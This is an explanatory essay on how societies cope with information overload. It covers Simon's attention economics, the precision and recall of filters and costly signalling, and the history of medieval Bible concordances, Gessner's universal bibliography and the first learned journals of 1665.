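# How societies find their way through too much information, from printed indexes to provenance standards

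## What finding tools do and why abundance calls for them

A finding tool is anything that leads readers to the part they need in a large collection of texts. Book indexes, library catalogues and search engines are all finding tools. People build them when there is more to read than anyone can read, a condition usually called information overload. Publishers, journals, reviewers and rating systems do related work by choosing texts, checking them or vouching for them.

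Someone who finishes a book a week for sixty years reads about 3,100 books, and faster printing and cheaper storage don't raise that total. If the number of books doubles, the share that person can read halves.

In a 1971 talk, Herbert Simon, a scholar of decision-making in organisations who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that attention was central to the problem of too much information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the comparison with which he began. His neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, one male and one female, and soon there were many rabbits and too little lettuce. Information likewise uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

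Most of the burden of a text therefore falls on its readers. Simon told friends to calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions. The same calculation applies to any message. If a writer spends ten minutes on a memo and a thousand colleagues each spend a minute reading it, the memo takes up nearly seventeen hours of people's time. Writers have little reason to hold back when readers spend almost all of that time.

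Organisations tend to overlook how much their people can read. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's story of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of international news. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials, or the foreign minister, could read any faster. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon's rule that a new system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. It can do this by storing material that people would otherwise have to receive, or by condensing a large input into an output that takes less time to read. A catalogue does the first, since it lets books sit unread until somebody wants one, and an abstract does the second.

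Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, was less keen on leanness. He wanted some duplication because if everything passes through one gatekeeper who drops something important, nobody else has it. How much of a drawback duplication is depends on how much bad material is in circulation.

### Four jobs

Suppose a gardener wants to know whether a certain fungus will kill an apple tree. The gardener first has to locate pages on the subject. Some of those pages are careful and some are nonsense, so somebody has to judge them. The best treatment may run to forty pages of plant pathology, of which the gardener needs two sentences, so somebody has to condense it. Finally, if a leaflet carries the name of an agricultural institute, somebody has to vouch for its origin, which means establishing whether the institute really issued it.

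A tool can do one of these jobs well and the others not at all. An index locates a passage whether or not it is correct. A book review judges and condenses a book, but helps only readers who have already come across the review. A genuine signature on a document confirms who issued it, but the document may still contain false statements.

In *Too Much to Know*, the historian Ann Blair (2011) divides the work differently, into four basic moves of information management: selecting, summarizing, sorting and storing. Selecting is close to judging, summarizing is condensing, and sorting and storing both help someone locate something later. Vouching has no counterpart on Blair's list. A reviewer in *Books and Culture* noticed the gap and asked how a reader knows that a book is what it claims to be and comes from the author it names. That question deserves a place of its own because readers often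 judge a text by who wrote it, and a forger can exploit that.

### Precision, recall and the size of the flood

Precision and recall measure how well a tool locates or judges items. Precision is the share of the items a filter lets through that are good or relevant. Recall is the share of all good or relevant items that the filter lets through.

Suppose a collection has 100 documents, and 10 of them are relevant to a reader's question. A search returns 8 documents, 6 of them relevant. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise alone, so a tool's maker who quotes only one tells the reader rather little. A search that returns the whole collection has 100% recall but 10% precision, while a search that returns a single relevant document has 100% precision but 10% recall.

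Both measures also depend on what counts as relevant. A document is relevant if it fits what the person needs to know, which may differ from what they typed. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe a reader who wants to know about red wine, white wine and heart attacks. One document reports a speech that had at its heart an attack on the wine lobby over the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. It contains nearly every search word but is useless to the reader.

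An editor, a piece of software or a reader's habit of skimming can all act as filters. Suppose one of them passes 90% of good items and 5% of bad ones. If 100 good items and 100 bad ones arrive, it passes 90 good and 5 bad, so about 95% of what gets through is good. If the filter stays the same but 99 bad items arrive for every good one, the same 100 good items come with 9,900 bad ones. The filter still passes 90 good items, but it also passes 495 bad ones, so about 15% of what gets through is good.

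| Bad items per good one | Good items passed, out of 100 | Bad items passed | Share of passed items that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 9 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 18 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

With r bad items for each good one, precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05r). Recall is 90% in every row of the table. Anyone who tested the filter on known good and known bad items would find it as accurate as before.

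The reader would notice, though, because someone with time for 20 items a week used to get 19 good ones and now gets 3. The filter's workload has also grown, since finding the same 90 good items now requires examining 10,000 items instead of 200. If the filter is an editor, the editor's attention is as scarce as the reader's.

With 99 bad items for every good one, the filter would have to pass only about one bad item in 2,000 for 95% of what the reader gets to be good again. That is a hundredfold improvement on the one in 20 it passes now. Making the filter stricter is easier, but this usually rejects more good items too. If a stricter setting passed 50% of the good items and 0.5% of the bad, only about half of what the reader got would be good, and the reader would miss half of all the good work.

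Several checks in a row do better than one. If a second filter of the same quality checks whatever the first one passes, 81 good items survive along with about 25 bad ones, so precision is 77%. A third check raises it to 98%, with 73 good items left. These gains require the checks to make unrelated mistakes. If the second checker relies on the same surface features as the first, most bad items that get past the first will also get past the second, and the second check will mostly add delay.

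Deutsch's duplication is the opposite arrangement, in which an item gets through if either of two gatekeepers accepts it. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, recall rises to 99%, but the share of bad items that pass nearly doubles, to 9.75%. This is a worthwhile trade when good and bad items arrive in equal numbers, because precision only falls to 91%. But precision falls to 9% when bad items outnumber good ones 99 to one.

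### Signs of effort

Few readers can check a text's claims themselves, and those who can rarely have the time, so readers rely on rough signs of quality. Fluent prose takes practice, and usually some grasp of the subject. A long manuscript takes months. Printing costs money before anyone has bought a copy, and a publisher that puts its imprint on bad books loses money and then customers. These signs don't prove that a text is right, and clumsy writers with good ideas have always suffered from them, but each is a costly signal, meaning that it is harder to achieve with poor work than with good work. Readers apply the same reasoning beyond books. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists cover letters, dating profiles and letters of apology among the messages that people use to judge each other.

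The standard account, economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), starts with an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Weaker workers are worth 1 to the employer and stronger workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a weaker worker 1, in money, time and strain, and a stronger worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for stronger workers, whose cost is 0.75, but not for weaker workers, whose cost is 1.5. The employer's rule therefore identifies everyone correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units gives the same result.

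Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more capable workers. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of education to a tenth for both kinds of worker in his example. Everyone now clears the old bar, so the employer learns nothing from it. But the employer can tell the workers apart again by raising the bar to somewhere between 10 and 20 units, because education still costs the weaker worker twice as much. If the invention instead makes education equally cheap for both, no bar will separate them, since any amount worth paying for one is worth paying for the other.

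So the damage comes from eliminating the difference in effort between good and poor work. A general fall in effort does less harm, as long as readers can raise their standards. They often can't raise them much for texts, because prose can only get so fluent, and readers who demand greater length as proof of effort have to spend more time reading.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models applicants who use generative AI, software that writes text on request. In the model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the applicant's effort, the applicant's expertise, the boost the software gives that applicant, and chance. The evaluator sees only the total. If the boost is somewhat larger for weak applicants, or unrelated to expertise, the evaluator makes more mistakes. If experts gain far more than others, the differences in quality grow and the evaluator makes fewer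 mistakes than before. Accuracy can also improve if weak applicants gain so much that they overtake the experts, because an evaluator who knows this can treat polish as a warning. Making writing easier therefore does not have to ruin it as a signal, although *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured such a loss in an online market for freelance work.

A reader who relies on rough signs of quality is using a filter, so the earlier arithmetic applies. When poor work can easily imitate the signs of good work, there is likely to be more of it, and a larger share gets past the filter. If a filter that used to pass 5% of bad items now passes 20%, precision falls from 95% to 82% when good and bad items are equally common, and from 15% to about 4% when there are 99 bad items for every good one.

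An imprint works slightly differently as a signal from fluency or length. Spence's job applicants seldom enter the market and have no reputation to protect, so the effort and expense of acquiring the signal take the place of one. A publisher returns every season and has a reputation to lose. Making text easier to produce doesn't make that reputation easier to earn, but it does make the publisher's name more tempting to forge, and it can overwhelm the publisher's editors with submissions.

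### Collective epistemics

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people should determine what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a wider field that also covers how other people and institutions help or hinder that effort, and how groups pursue truth. In this wider sense, collective epistemics is how well a society as a whole forms, checks and corrects its beliefs.

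Goldman (2010), in *Systems-oriented social epistemology*, proposes judging institutions by whether they lead people to more truth and less error than the alternatives. Goldman applies this test to rival kinds of court procedure, and to traditional journalism and blogs. It suits finding tools just as well. Most people never see most of the texts that bear on what they believe, and a tool that many of them share determines which ones they do see. If a thousand careful readers start from the same list, and it leaves out the study that matters, they can all make the same mistake, and each will take the others' agreement as confirmation. Correcting mistakes also depends on these tools, because a published refutation changes little if readers of the original claim have no way to come across it.

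A tool that helps readers find things may still not help them believe what is true. A search for testimonials that a herb cures cancer may return ten, all on the subject, which is perfect precision if measured by relevance. A short, clear summary can leave out the one qualification that mattered. Martin Shubik, an economist who spoke alongside Simon and Deutsch, said in a passage Caulfield also reproduces that full accounts are a poor way to protect the average shareholder, because a swindler can do very well by giving the unwary details and footnotes they do not understand.

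## Concordances, indexes and universal bibliographies, 1230–1700

A concordance is an alphabetical list of the words in a text, with every place where each occurs. Dominican friars at the convent of Saint-Jacques in Paris compiled the first concordance to the Latin Bible, which was in use by 1247. Theologians of the period worked out what a word of scripture meant by comparing the passages that contained it, and teachers in Paris had been adding lists of parallel passages to their commentaries for some decades. A complete list took much more work, and Rouse and Rouse (1974) argue in *The Verbal Concordance to the Scriptures* that it required the manpower of a religious order whose members were already immersed in the Bible.

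### An address for every word

Page numbers could not show where a word occurred, because handwritten Bibles broke their pages at different places. In older Bibles, even the chapters began at different points. The friars adopted a newer set of chapter divisions, which tradition credits to the theologian Stephen Langton. These divisions existed by 1203, were widely accepted at the university by the 1230s, and are still used in Bibles with minor changes. Bibles had no verse divisions until the sixteenth century, so the friars mentally divided each chapter into seven equal parts, lettered A to G.

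The concordance opens with the cry "A, a, a", roughly "Ah, ah, ah", and the first reference under it is "Je. I.c.", meaning the third seventh of Jeremiah, chapter 1. That chapter has 19 verses in a modern Bible, so the third seventh is about verses 6 to 8. In verse 6 Jeremiah protests to God that he is too young to speak. The next reference, "XIIII.d.", omits the book name because it is also to Jeremiah, this time the fourth seventh of chapter 14.

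The letters required no marks in the Bible itself, so they worked in any copy that had the new chapters, but they were only approximate. If all the verses were equally long, Jeremiah's protest would straddle the line between b and c, and a later concordance by English Dominicans puts it under b. A reader who missed it would have had to look a few lines higher.

### How the friars divided the work

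Some of the friars' drafts survive because fifteenth-century bookbinders used them as scrap. Rouse and Rouse used the fragments to reconstruct all or part of five quires (sets of folded leaves), each in a different hand. One covers words beginning with St-, one covers Ta- to To-, one covers U, and two cover parts of V.

The mistakes in the St- quire show how the work proceeded. Its writer put all the words beginning with Str- after those beginning with Stu-, and entered *stirps* and all its phrases several columns too late. Someone alphabetising single references would have misplaced them one at a time, so the friars must first have collected references word by word and gathered those for each family of words in one place, probably on a loose leaf. Each man then put one stretch of the alphabet in order, and someone made a clean copy of the whole concordance. The writer of the St- quire left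 the rest of his last page blank, presumably because a colleague was responsible for Su-.

Rouse and Rouse estimate that compiling the concordance meant recording some 100,000 occurrences of roughly 10,000 words. They counted the entries on eight pages of one manuscript. If those pages are typical, the whole would contain 11,800 words and 129,000 references, but they warn that the margin of error is "unavoidably large". The manuscript contains a later version of the concordance, so the original may have been a different size.

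No evidence favours 1230, the date many reference works give for the concordance. Hugh of St Cher, the theologian usually credited with it, held a chair at Saint-Jacques from 1230 to 1235, and finishing it in his first year there would have been remarkably quick. The earliest surviving record connecting him with the concordance dates from about 1315, but his Bible commentaries occasionally use the A-to-G letters, which suggests that the project was under way in his time. The earliest firm date comes from the abbey of Jumièges in Normandy, where a prior whose term ended in about 1247 had a copy made.

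### Getting the length right

The Saint-Jacques concordance listed references without quoting the passages. A preacher who wanted a striking passage about a horse had to look up every reference under *equus* to find one. Around the middle of the century, Richard of Stavensby and other English Dominicans, probably working at the same convent, tried to fix this by quoting nearly a full sentence for each reference. They also added a column of code numbers for the grammar of each word, with 1 for the nominative case, 6 for the ablative and a line over the number for the plural. The result filled seven or eight volumes. Apart from some volumes of what seems to be the original set, only abridgements and fragments survive.

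A new version, in existence by 1286, cut the quotations to a few words each and normally fitted into one large volume. At least 80 manuscripts of it survive, against about two dozen of the original. It owed much of this success to Paris stationers, the booksellers who served the university. They kept a master copy in 108 separate sections of six leaves and hired these out, so several scribes could copy different parts at once. The friars had done the compiling themselves, but wealthy churchmen paid for the copies, many of which had gold leaf and decorated initials.

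Preachers used the concordance most, and it may have changed how they preached. Rouse and Rouse compared collections of Paris sermons from 1230–31, 1272–73 and about 1301, and found that stringing biblical quotations together became widespread only at the end of the century, when stationers' copies of the concordance were multiplying. Three collections are a small sample, but Thomas Waleys, who wrote a handbook for preachers, made the same connection in the 1340s. He called this style very easy because concordances made the quotations easy to find.

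### Words and subjects

A concordance may list every passage that uses the word "anger" but miss those that say "wrath" instead. For a subject index, an indexer chooses topics and lists the relevant passages under each, whatever words they use. Subject indexes appeared at about the same time as concordances. Dominicans indexed the Bible by topic as well as by word, and one of them, Robert Kilwardby, applied the A-to-G letters to his tables and summaries of the Church Fathers.

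In an excerpt from *Index, A History of the* (2022) on Literary Hub, Dennis Duncan, a historian of the index, describes how John Marbeck, a chorister at Windsor, compiled a concordance to the English Bible. In March 1543 Henry VIII's religious authorities searched the house of Marbeck, whom they accused of copying out a banned tract by John Calvin. They also found half of the concordance. Heresy was punishable by burning, and the bishops who questioned Marbeck could not believe that a man with so little Latin had produced it without help. He explained that he took the places from a Latin concordance and looked them up in an English Bible. He had reached the letter L, so he asked the bishops to give him some words from later in the alphabet. By the next day, alone in prison, he had written the entries. He was pardoned but lost his drafts, began again, and published the concordance seven years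 after his arrest.

Duncan argues that Marbeck owed his life to having made a mere list of words, with no interpretation and therefore no heresy. That is nearly right, but compiling a concordance still involves choices. A compiler has to choose which text to list, and Marbeck took care to say in his preface that he had used "the moste allowed translation". The medieval concordances left out most of the words that never change their form, such as prepositions, and the three versions do not list all the same passages. Still, Marbeck's method was mechanical enough for a hostile examiner to set a test and check the answers.

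No such test would work for the index to *Feudal England*, a late nineteenth-century book by the historian J. Horace Round. Round thought that Edward Freeman, the professor of modern history at Oxford, had led the subject astray. He spread his complaints over some 600 pages and collected them all in the index under Freeman's name. The dozens of sub-entries, each with its page numbers, include "imagines facts", "evades difficulties" and "his wild dream". Round makes one concession, "right as to the shield-wall". Someone who read only the index would learn Round's verdict without seeing any of his evidence.

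Round is an extreme case, as Duncan says, and most indexers are far more discreet. But they still decide which topics get an entry and what to call them, so a reader who looks under a different name may conclude that the book doesn't cover the subject. Readers evidently found indexes useful all the same. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Lord Campbell could boast that he had tried to make them compulsory by law in new books. Concordances remained a specialist tool until computers turned them into full-text search.

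### From one book to all of them

Whereas a concordance helps readers search a single book, Vincent of Beauvais, a thirteenth-century Dominican, tried to deal with all the books he could get. *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (Blair, 2003) quotes the preface to his *Speculum maius* (1255), in which he blamed "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". He therefore selected excerpts, which he called flowers, from every author he had been able to read and arranged them in a four-volume compendium. Smaller collections of excerpts were called florilegia, from the Latin for gathering flowers. When Thomas of Ireland compiled one for preachers in 1306, he arranged it alphabetically and explained that he was following the manner of the concordances.

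Vincent made his complaint two centuries before Gutenberg. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books Western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* reproduces the paper's totals for each century.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed copies |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 million | none |
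| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 million |
| 17th | no estimate | 532 million |
| 18th | no estimate | 984 million |

The two columns use different methods. The manuscript figures are estimates of individual handwritten books, corrected for regions and periods that are under-represented in the surviving evidence, as Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains. For print, Buringh and Van Zanden counted editions and multiplied them by an assumed print run. They assumed an average of 100 copies in the 1450s, rising to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800, according to the appendix quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*. They did not adjust for editions that left no trace, so they regard their print totals as minimums.

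Other estimates for the first half-century of print are higher. Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* gives 17 million copies, of which about 520,000 survive, and *On the transmission of texts* (2025) lists an estimate of about 18.5 million. These differences are small compared with the growth in output. By Buringh and Van Zanden's figures, Western Europe produced about 18,000 manuscripts a year in the thirteenth century and 2.2 million printed books a year in the sixteenth, about 120 times as many.

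Lower costs explain much of this. Our World in Data cites a comparison from Florence in 1483, when the Ripoli Press charged three florins for work on a translation of Plato and a scribe would have charged one for the same work. The press produced 1,025 copies, while the scribe would have produced one.

Cheaper books gave scholars access to more different titles. A typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century owned about 60 books, according to Blair. A hundred years later Montaigne had about a thousand, which was exceptional for a private library, and in the early eighteenth century Montesquieu owned more than three thousand.

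### Gessner's lists

Conrad Gessner, a Swiss physician and naturalist, thought that kings, princes and the learned should address what he called a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". He contributed a bibliography, a list of existing works, regardless of who holds them. He published the *Bibliotheca universalis* in Zurich in 1545, at 29, after almost three years of work that he compared to being trapped in a labyrinth.

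The book covers authors who wrote in Latin, Greek or Hebrew, including those whose works had been lost. It lists them alphabetically by first name, as medieval custom required, so the anatomist Vesalius would come under Andreas. Each entry gives a short life of the author, then lists the works, with places and dates of printing, printers and editors where these apply. Counts of the titles vary partly because the project grew. History of Information's *Conrad Gessner Issues the First Universal Bibliography Since the Invention of Printing* gives about 12,000 for the 1545 book and about 15,000 with the 1555 appendix.

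A list by author is little help in finding out who has written about plants, so Gessner's *Pandectae* (1548–1549) rearranged the material by subject. He never completed the section on medicine, although he was a physician. History of Information's *Conrad Gessner Issues the First General Subject Index* describes his suggestion that a library write its own shelf numbers beside the works it held and use his volumes as its catalogue, by author and by subject. The library would still have to add any book that Gessner had missed.

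Scholars outside Europe attempted such lists earlier, and without printing. In 988 Ibn al-Nadim completed the *Fihrist*, an index of the books, from every nation, that existed in Arabic. It circulated only in manuscript until 1871 and, according to History of Information, had no influence on European bibliography. Ann Blair's *Too Much to Know* also compares Europe with China, where compilers sorted excerpts from older works by topic in large collections called *leishu*. Candidates for the civil service examinations, among others, used these collections. In Europe, preachers had created much of the early demand for such aids.

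Gessner was also unusually clear about how people should use big books. In his *Historia animalium* (1551), an alphabetical work on animals, he wrote that reading such a book from beginning to end would be more tedious than useful, and that its value lay in consulting it from time to time (*per intervalla*). The Latin verb for consulting normally meant asking advice of people or oracles. Blair had found no earlier author who said that a book was for consulting rather than reading through. The practice must have been much older, since hardly anyone can have read a concordance straight through.

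### Slips, scissors and handmade indexes

In the *Pandectae* Gessner also explained how to index a book. The indexer writes each entry on a slip of paper, arranges the slips in order, and holds them in place with string or a little paste until the order is final. To save copying, the indexer can cut passages out of a printed book. This takes two copies, because cutting a passage from one side of a leaf ruins the text on the other.

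Gessner seems to have followed his own advice. His working copy of the *Bibliotheca*, which Blair identifies as an early state of the printed book, has two blocks of text cut from their original sheets and pasted into a bottom margin, and the published version prints them in that place. He also filled the copy with handwritten additions, many of which never reached print. He cut up his letters to file the pieces by subject, and had to tell one correspondent that he could not go back to a letter to answer it again.

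Others worked in the same way. The Italian polymath Girolamo Cardano boasted that cutting and pasting put a book in order in three days, when copying it out could take a year. The naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi thanked his wife for putting together his five-volume *Lexicon of Inanimate Things*, which probably meant arranging and fastening a vast number of slips for the printer. In the later seventeenth century Vincent Placcius, a professor in Hamburg, kept his slips on labelled hooks in a specially built cabinet. A bound notebook runs out of room under a popular heading, and moving a note means copying it again. Placcius could avoid this by hanging the slip on another hook. Few people had the money for such a cabinet or the time to fill it.

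Readers also repaired printed indexes. The 1508 edition of Erasmus's *Adages*, a huge collection of proverbs, had an index of 257 topics in no particular order. One owner numbered the topics and wrote out an alphabetical list of them, using the numbers to refer back to the printed index. A new edition in 1515 included a similar but more cumbersome printed aid. Printers knew that indexes sold books, so they advertised indexes on title pages, occasionally in books that had none. In many surviving reference books, most of the handwritten notes are in the index, where owners corrected page numbers or added keywords they had expected to find.

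Complaints about too many books led to still more books, which Blair points out were often especially large. Theodor Zwinger's *Theatrum humanae vitae*, a compilation of excerpts and examples, had 1,400 large pages in 1565 and was about five times as long by 1604. A successor in 1631 filled eight volumes. By Herbert Simon's rule, from the previous section, even a book this large could save attention, as long as it condensed more than it contained and its users read only the page they needed. The index made it possible to read that selectively. Demand was strong enough that Ambrogio Calepino's dictionary of 1503 went through some 150 editions by 1785.

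### The critics of shortcuts

Many seventeenth-century scholars thought learning had been in decline since about 1600 and blamed reference aids. Meric Casaubon, an English scholar, recommended reading good authors tirelessly instead of taking any "shorter way". Pierre-Daniel Huet complained that so many summaries, indexes and dictionaries had weakened the passion that once made people learned. English writers of the Restoration coined "index-raker" for authors who padded their books with quotations.

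This forecast held up badly. The century that was supposedly losing its learning produced the work of Kepler, Galileo and Newton, and some of its best minds liked shortcuts. Leibniz reportedly had a cabinet made to Placcius's instructions, and Newton folded down the corners of pages to point at the passages he wanted. Duncan treats today's worries about search engines as a return of the same old fear. Learning could flourish while people used indexes heavily, though nobody can rule out that indexes harmed some people's reading, because there is no seventeenth century without them to compare.

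Galileo complained more specifically about philosophers who investigated natural phenomena by retiring to their studies and checking an index to see whether Aristotle had mentioned them. The index led them quickly to Aristotle's opinion, but they wrongly assumed that this settled the matter. A better index would not have corrected that mistake, because learning about projectiles required observing crossbows and cannons.

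The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel, author of a popular manual on note-taking, complained that large reference books left out page and chapter numbers, mangled passages and names, and drew on only a few authors. These complaints were sound, since an excerpt without a page number is hard to check against its source. Yet Drexel assumed that his readers owned a few such books, even though the eight-volume successor to Zwinger cost 70 florins before binding.

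The French librarian Gabriel Naudé recommended buying such works for any library, because life was short and a learned person now had to know so much. He also told a story about how they could mislead, since a learned passage that once showed long work could now be copied quickly from a dictionary. A scholar of considerable reputation came across a difficult word, looked it up in one of his fifty or so dictionaries, and copied out more than a page on it. He could not resist telling a friend who was watching that anyone who saw the passage would think it had taken him over two days to compose.

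None of these tools showed readers which books were worth reading. Adrien Baillet feared a return to barbarism unless somebody separated the useful books from the useless ones. In 1685 he began publishing a collection of judgements on authors, which reached nine volumes but was only half finished.

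## Learned journals and book reviews, 1665–1850

Blair counts the book review, like the universal bibliography, among the new genres people developed because they felt there were too many books. A bibliographer can list a book without judging it or even seeing it, as Gessner did with lost works. A reviewer has to look inside the book, may misjudge it, and may make an enemy of its author. Reviews are most useful while a book is new and people are deciding whether to buy it, so they suit a periodical better than a large reference work.

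### The two journals of 1665

Denis de Sallo, a Paris magistrate, published the first issue of the *Journal des sçavans* ("scholars' journal") on 5 January 1665, backed by Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister. Colbert saw new knowledge as a possible danger to the state and wanted to control it, according to *The effects of revolution and war on academic discourse, 1785-1835*. According to the University of Oxford's *Le Journal des Sçavans*, Sallo promised readers that he would describe the contents of new books from all over Europe, mark the deaths of famous people with a list of their best books, and report experiments, inventions and the decisions of courts and censors.

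Sallo and a few helpers covered about eighty publications in three months. Harcourt Brown, in *Sallo, Denys De*, reports that half the books came from Paris and that science filled a quarter of the space. Some reviews were blunt, including one that sharply criticized a book on the geometry of columns. An account of a conference on comets treated the distinguished speakers with formal respect, but left little doubt that the astronomer Adrien Auzout's calculations were worth more than traditional lore.

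Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, corresponded with learned people all over Europe and hoped to make a living from his letters. Moxham (2016), in *Authors, Editors and Newsmongers*, describes how Oldenburg first tried to sell a handwritten newsletter of political and scholarly news for eight to ten pounds a year, but too few people wanted it. He then launched a printed monthly, the *Philosophical Transactions*, whose first issue was dated 6 March 1665. It cost ten or eleven shillings a year, a fifteenth of the newsletter's price or less. Oldenburg reckoned he needed to sell 300 copies to break even, and Moxham thinks he sold more.

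About half the scientific pages in the first issue came from French sources. Oldenburg translated two items from the *Journal des sçavans* without naming the journal. One was an obituary of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat, which he worded as if it had reached him in a letter. This looked better than borrowing from another journal because he was selling access to his correspondence.

An issue from 1667 shows how little the early *Transactions* resembled a modern scientific journal. It contained questions for travellers to the East Indies, a paragraph about a large lodestone given to the Royal Society, proposals for plant experiments that nobody had yet performed, a doctor's observations of ants, and a notice of a book on gemstones. Oldenburg had compiled or written most of this. He cut or rewrote other people's letters and sometimes printed hearsay. When Auzout criticised an instrument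 designed by Robert Hooke, Oldenburg annotated the letters before showing them to Hooke, evidently hoping for a forceful reply.

| | *Journal des sçavans* | *Philosophical Transactions* |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at first | Weekly | Monthly |
| Main contents | Reviews of books in all fields | Letters, observations, experiments and queries in science |
| Who chose them | Sallo and a few helpers, under Colbert's supervision | Oldenburg |
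| Who paid | Buyers, at five sous a number, with the state as sponsor | Buyers, with Oldenburg taking the profit or loss |

The difference lasted. Banks (2009), in *Starting science in the vernacular*, sampled both journals from 1665 to 1695 and found that reviews made up most of the items in the *Journal* throughout, but relatively few of those in the *Transactions*. Oldenburg printed accounts of books together at the back of each issue, but kept them scrupulously neutral. He also disclaimed any authority to decide between rival scientific claims. His readers learned who was working on what, but had to judge the work themselves.

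### Thirteen issues

Sallo's thirteenth number, on 30 March 1665, was his last. He had printed an enthusiastic review of a Gallican book, which defended the French church's independence from Rome. The pope's ambassador in Paris complained, and Moxham says this led Colbert to order the journal's suspension. Brown adds that Sallo had criticised papal policy and Rome's bans on French books, and had offended important people who were not used to seeing their work criticised in print. Officially, his offence was not submitting his page proofs for approval.

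Older reference works put more of the blame on angry authors. In 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Gallois* said that "the whole tribe of authors" cried the journal down, and *Sallo, Denis De* says that the scholar Gilles Ménage returned Sallo's abuse in a preface. Both accounts say Sallo gave up after three issues, but he published thirteen. Ménage's preface cannot have caused the suspension, because it came out months later, in 1666. Authors may well have complained in private too, but a minister closed the journal.

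Jean Gallois, who had probably helped Sallo from the start, revived the journal on 4 January 1666. He promised readers that he "would not presume to criticize, but simply give an account of the books". Readers could still learn from his summaries what a book contained, but would get no warning if it was bad.

Gallois did not keep his promise in every field. In 1668 the *Journal* published a critique by the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens of a book by the Scottish mathematician James Gregory. A dispute about mathematics was presumably less likely to involve the pope's ambassador. Gregory replied in the *Transactions*, and the argument continued in both journals for months. With two journals, an author criticised in one could answer in the other without the first editor's permission.

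According to the Académie des Inscriptions et Belles-Lettres' *Publications Journal des Savants*, the *Journal* had royal patronage from 1701, closed in 1792, during the Revolution, and was revived in 1816. From then until 1900, a committee under a government minister published it at public expense.

The Royal Society could license books itself, so the *Transactions* did not have to go through the ordinary censors, but the Society was responsible for keeping it politically and religiously acceptable. Oldenburg kept politics out of the journal, but in the summer of 1667 the government locked him in the Tower of London over remarks about the war with the Dutch in a letter to Paris. While he was there, unknown people published an issue of the *Transactions* without him. After his release he disowned it, mainly because it seemed to accept a French claim to the first human blood transfusion.

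### Baillet's sorting and Haller's 9,000 reviews

In the preface that Blair quotes, Adrien Baillet warned of a return to barbarism like that of the centuries after the fall of the Roman Empire. Those centuries had too few books, but readers also lose a good book when nobody can pick it out from the bad ones. Baillet wanted to sort the books people already had as well as the new ones, first setting aside those to throw out or forget, then picking out the useful ones from the rest.

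Baillet's *Jugemens des scavans sur les principaux ouvrages des auteurs* (roughly, "scholars' judgements on the principal works of authors") let readers compare several scholars' opinions in one place, but it also repeated any prejudice those scholars shared. By 1691 Antoine Boschet had published a book of reflections on Baillet's judgements.

Periodicals could cover new books as they appeared, unlike compendia, which fell behind the presses before they were finished. Review journals appeared in Leipzig in 1682 and in the Dutch Republic in 1684, and many more followed in the eighteenth century. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller, who wrote mostly for a learned journal in Göttingen, claimed to have produced 9,000 reviews in 31 years. That is about 290 a year, or 24 a month, according to a Times Higher Education review of Blair's *Too Much to Know*.

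That is roughly four books every five days, on top of Haller's own research. He can hardly have read them all from cover to cover, and Samuel Johnson would not have expected him to. Johnson said that a book might be good for nothing, or have only one thing in it worth knowing, and asked, "are we to read it all through?" If a review kept a few hundred subscribers from reading a bad book, together they saved far more time than Haller spent reviewing it, though they depended on him to have picked out the right pages.

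### Booksellers and puffs

Good reviews sell books, so booksellers have a reason to want control of them. In Britain, booksellers often had that control from the start. Ralph Griffiths, a London bookseller, founded the *Monthly Review* in 1749. In March 1750, it assured readers that *Memoirs of Fanny Hill*, which Griffiths himself had published, was no more indecent than novels in general. The book was a toned-down version of an erotic novel by John Cleland, and the authorities had arrested Griffiths over the original a few months earlier.

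Only some of the reviews in the *Monthly* were advertisements, since Griffiths needed readers to trust it, particularly after the rival *Critical Review* appeared in 1756. But reviewers did not sign their work, so readers could not tell which reviews came from someone with a stake in the book. Anonymity let reviewers be frank about powerful or well-connected authors, but it protected reviewers with a grudge or a financial interest just as well.

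Contemporaries called paid or self-interested praise "puffing". In Richard Brinsley Sheridan's comedy *The Critic* (1779), Mr Puff makes his living by it and explains its varieties, including the puff direct, the puff collusive and the puff oblique.

Party loyalty also distorted reviewers' judgement. The *Edinburgh Review*, founded in 1802, became a Whig journal, and the publisher John Murray launched the *Quarterly Review* in 1809 as a Tory rival. In 1818 the Tory politician John Wilson Croker, writing anonymously in the *Quarterly*, ridiculed John Keats's long poem *Endymion* and linked Keats to the radical editor Leigh Hunt. Croker admitted that he had not got past the first of the poem's four books.

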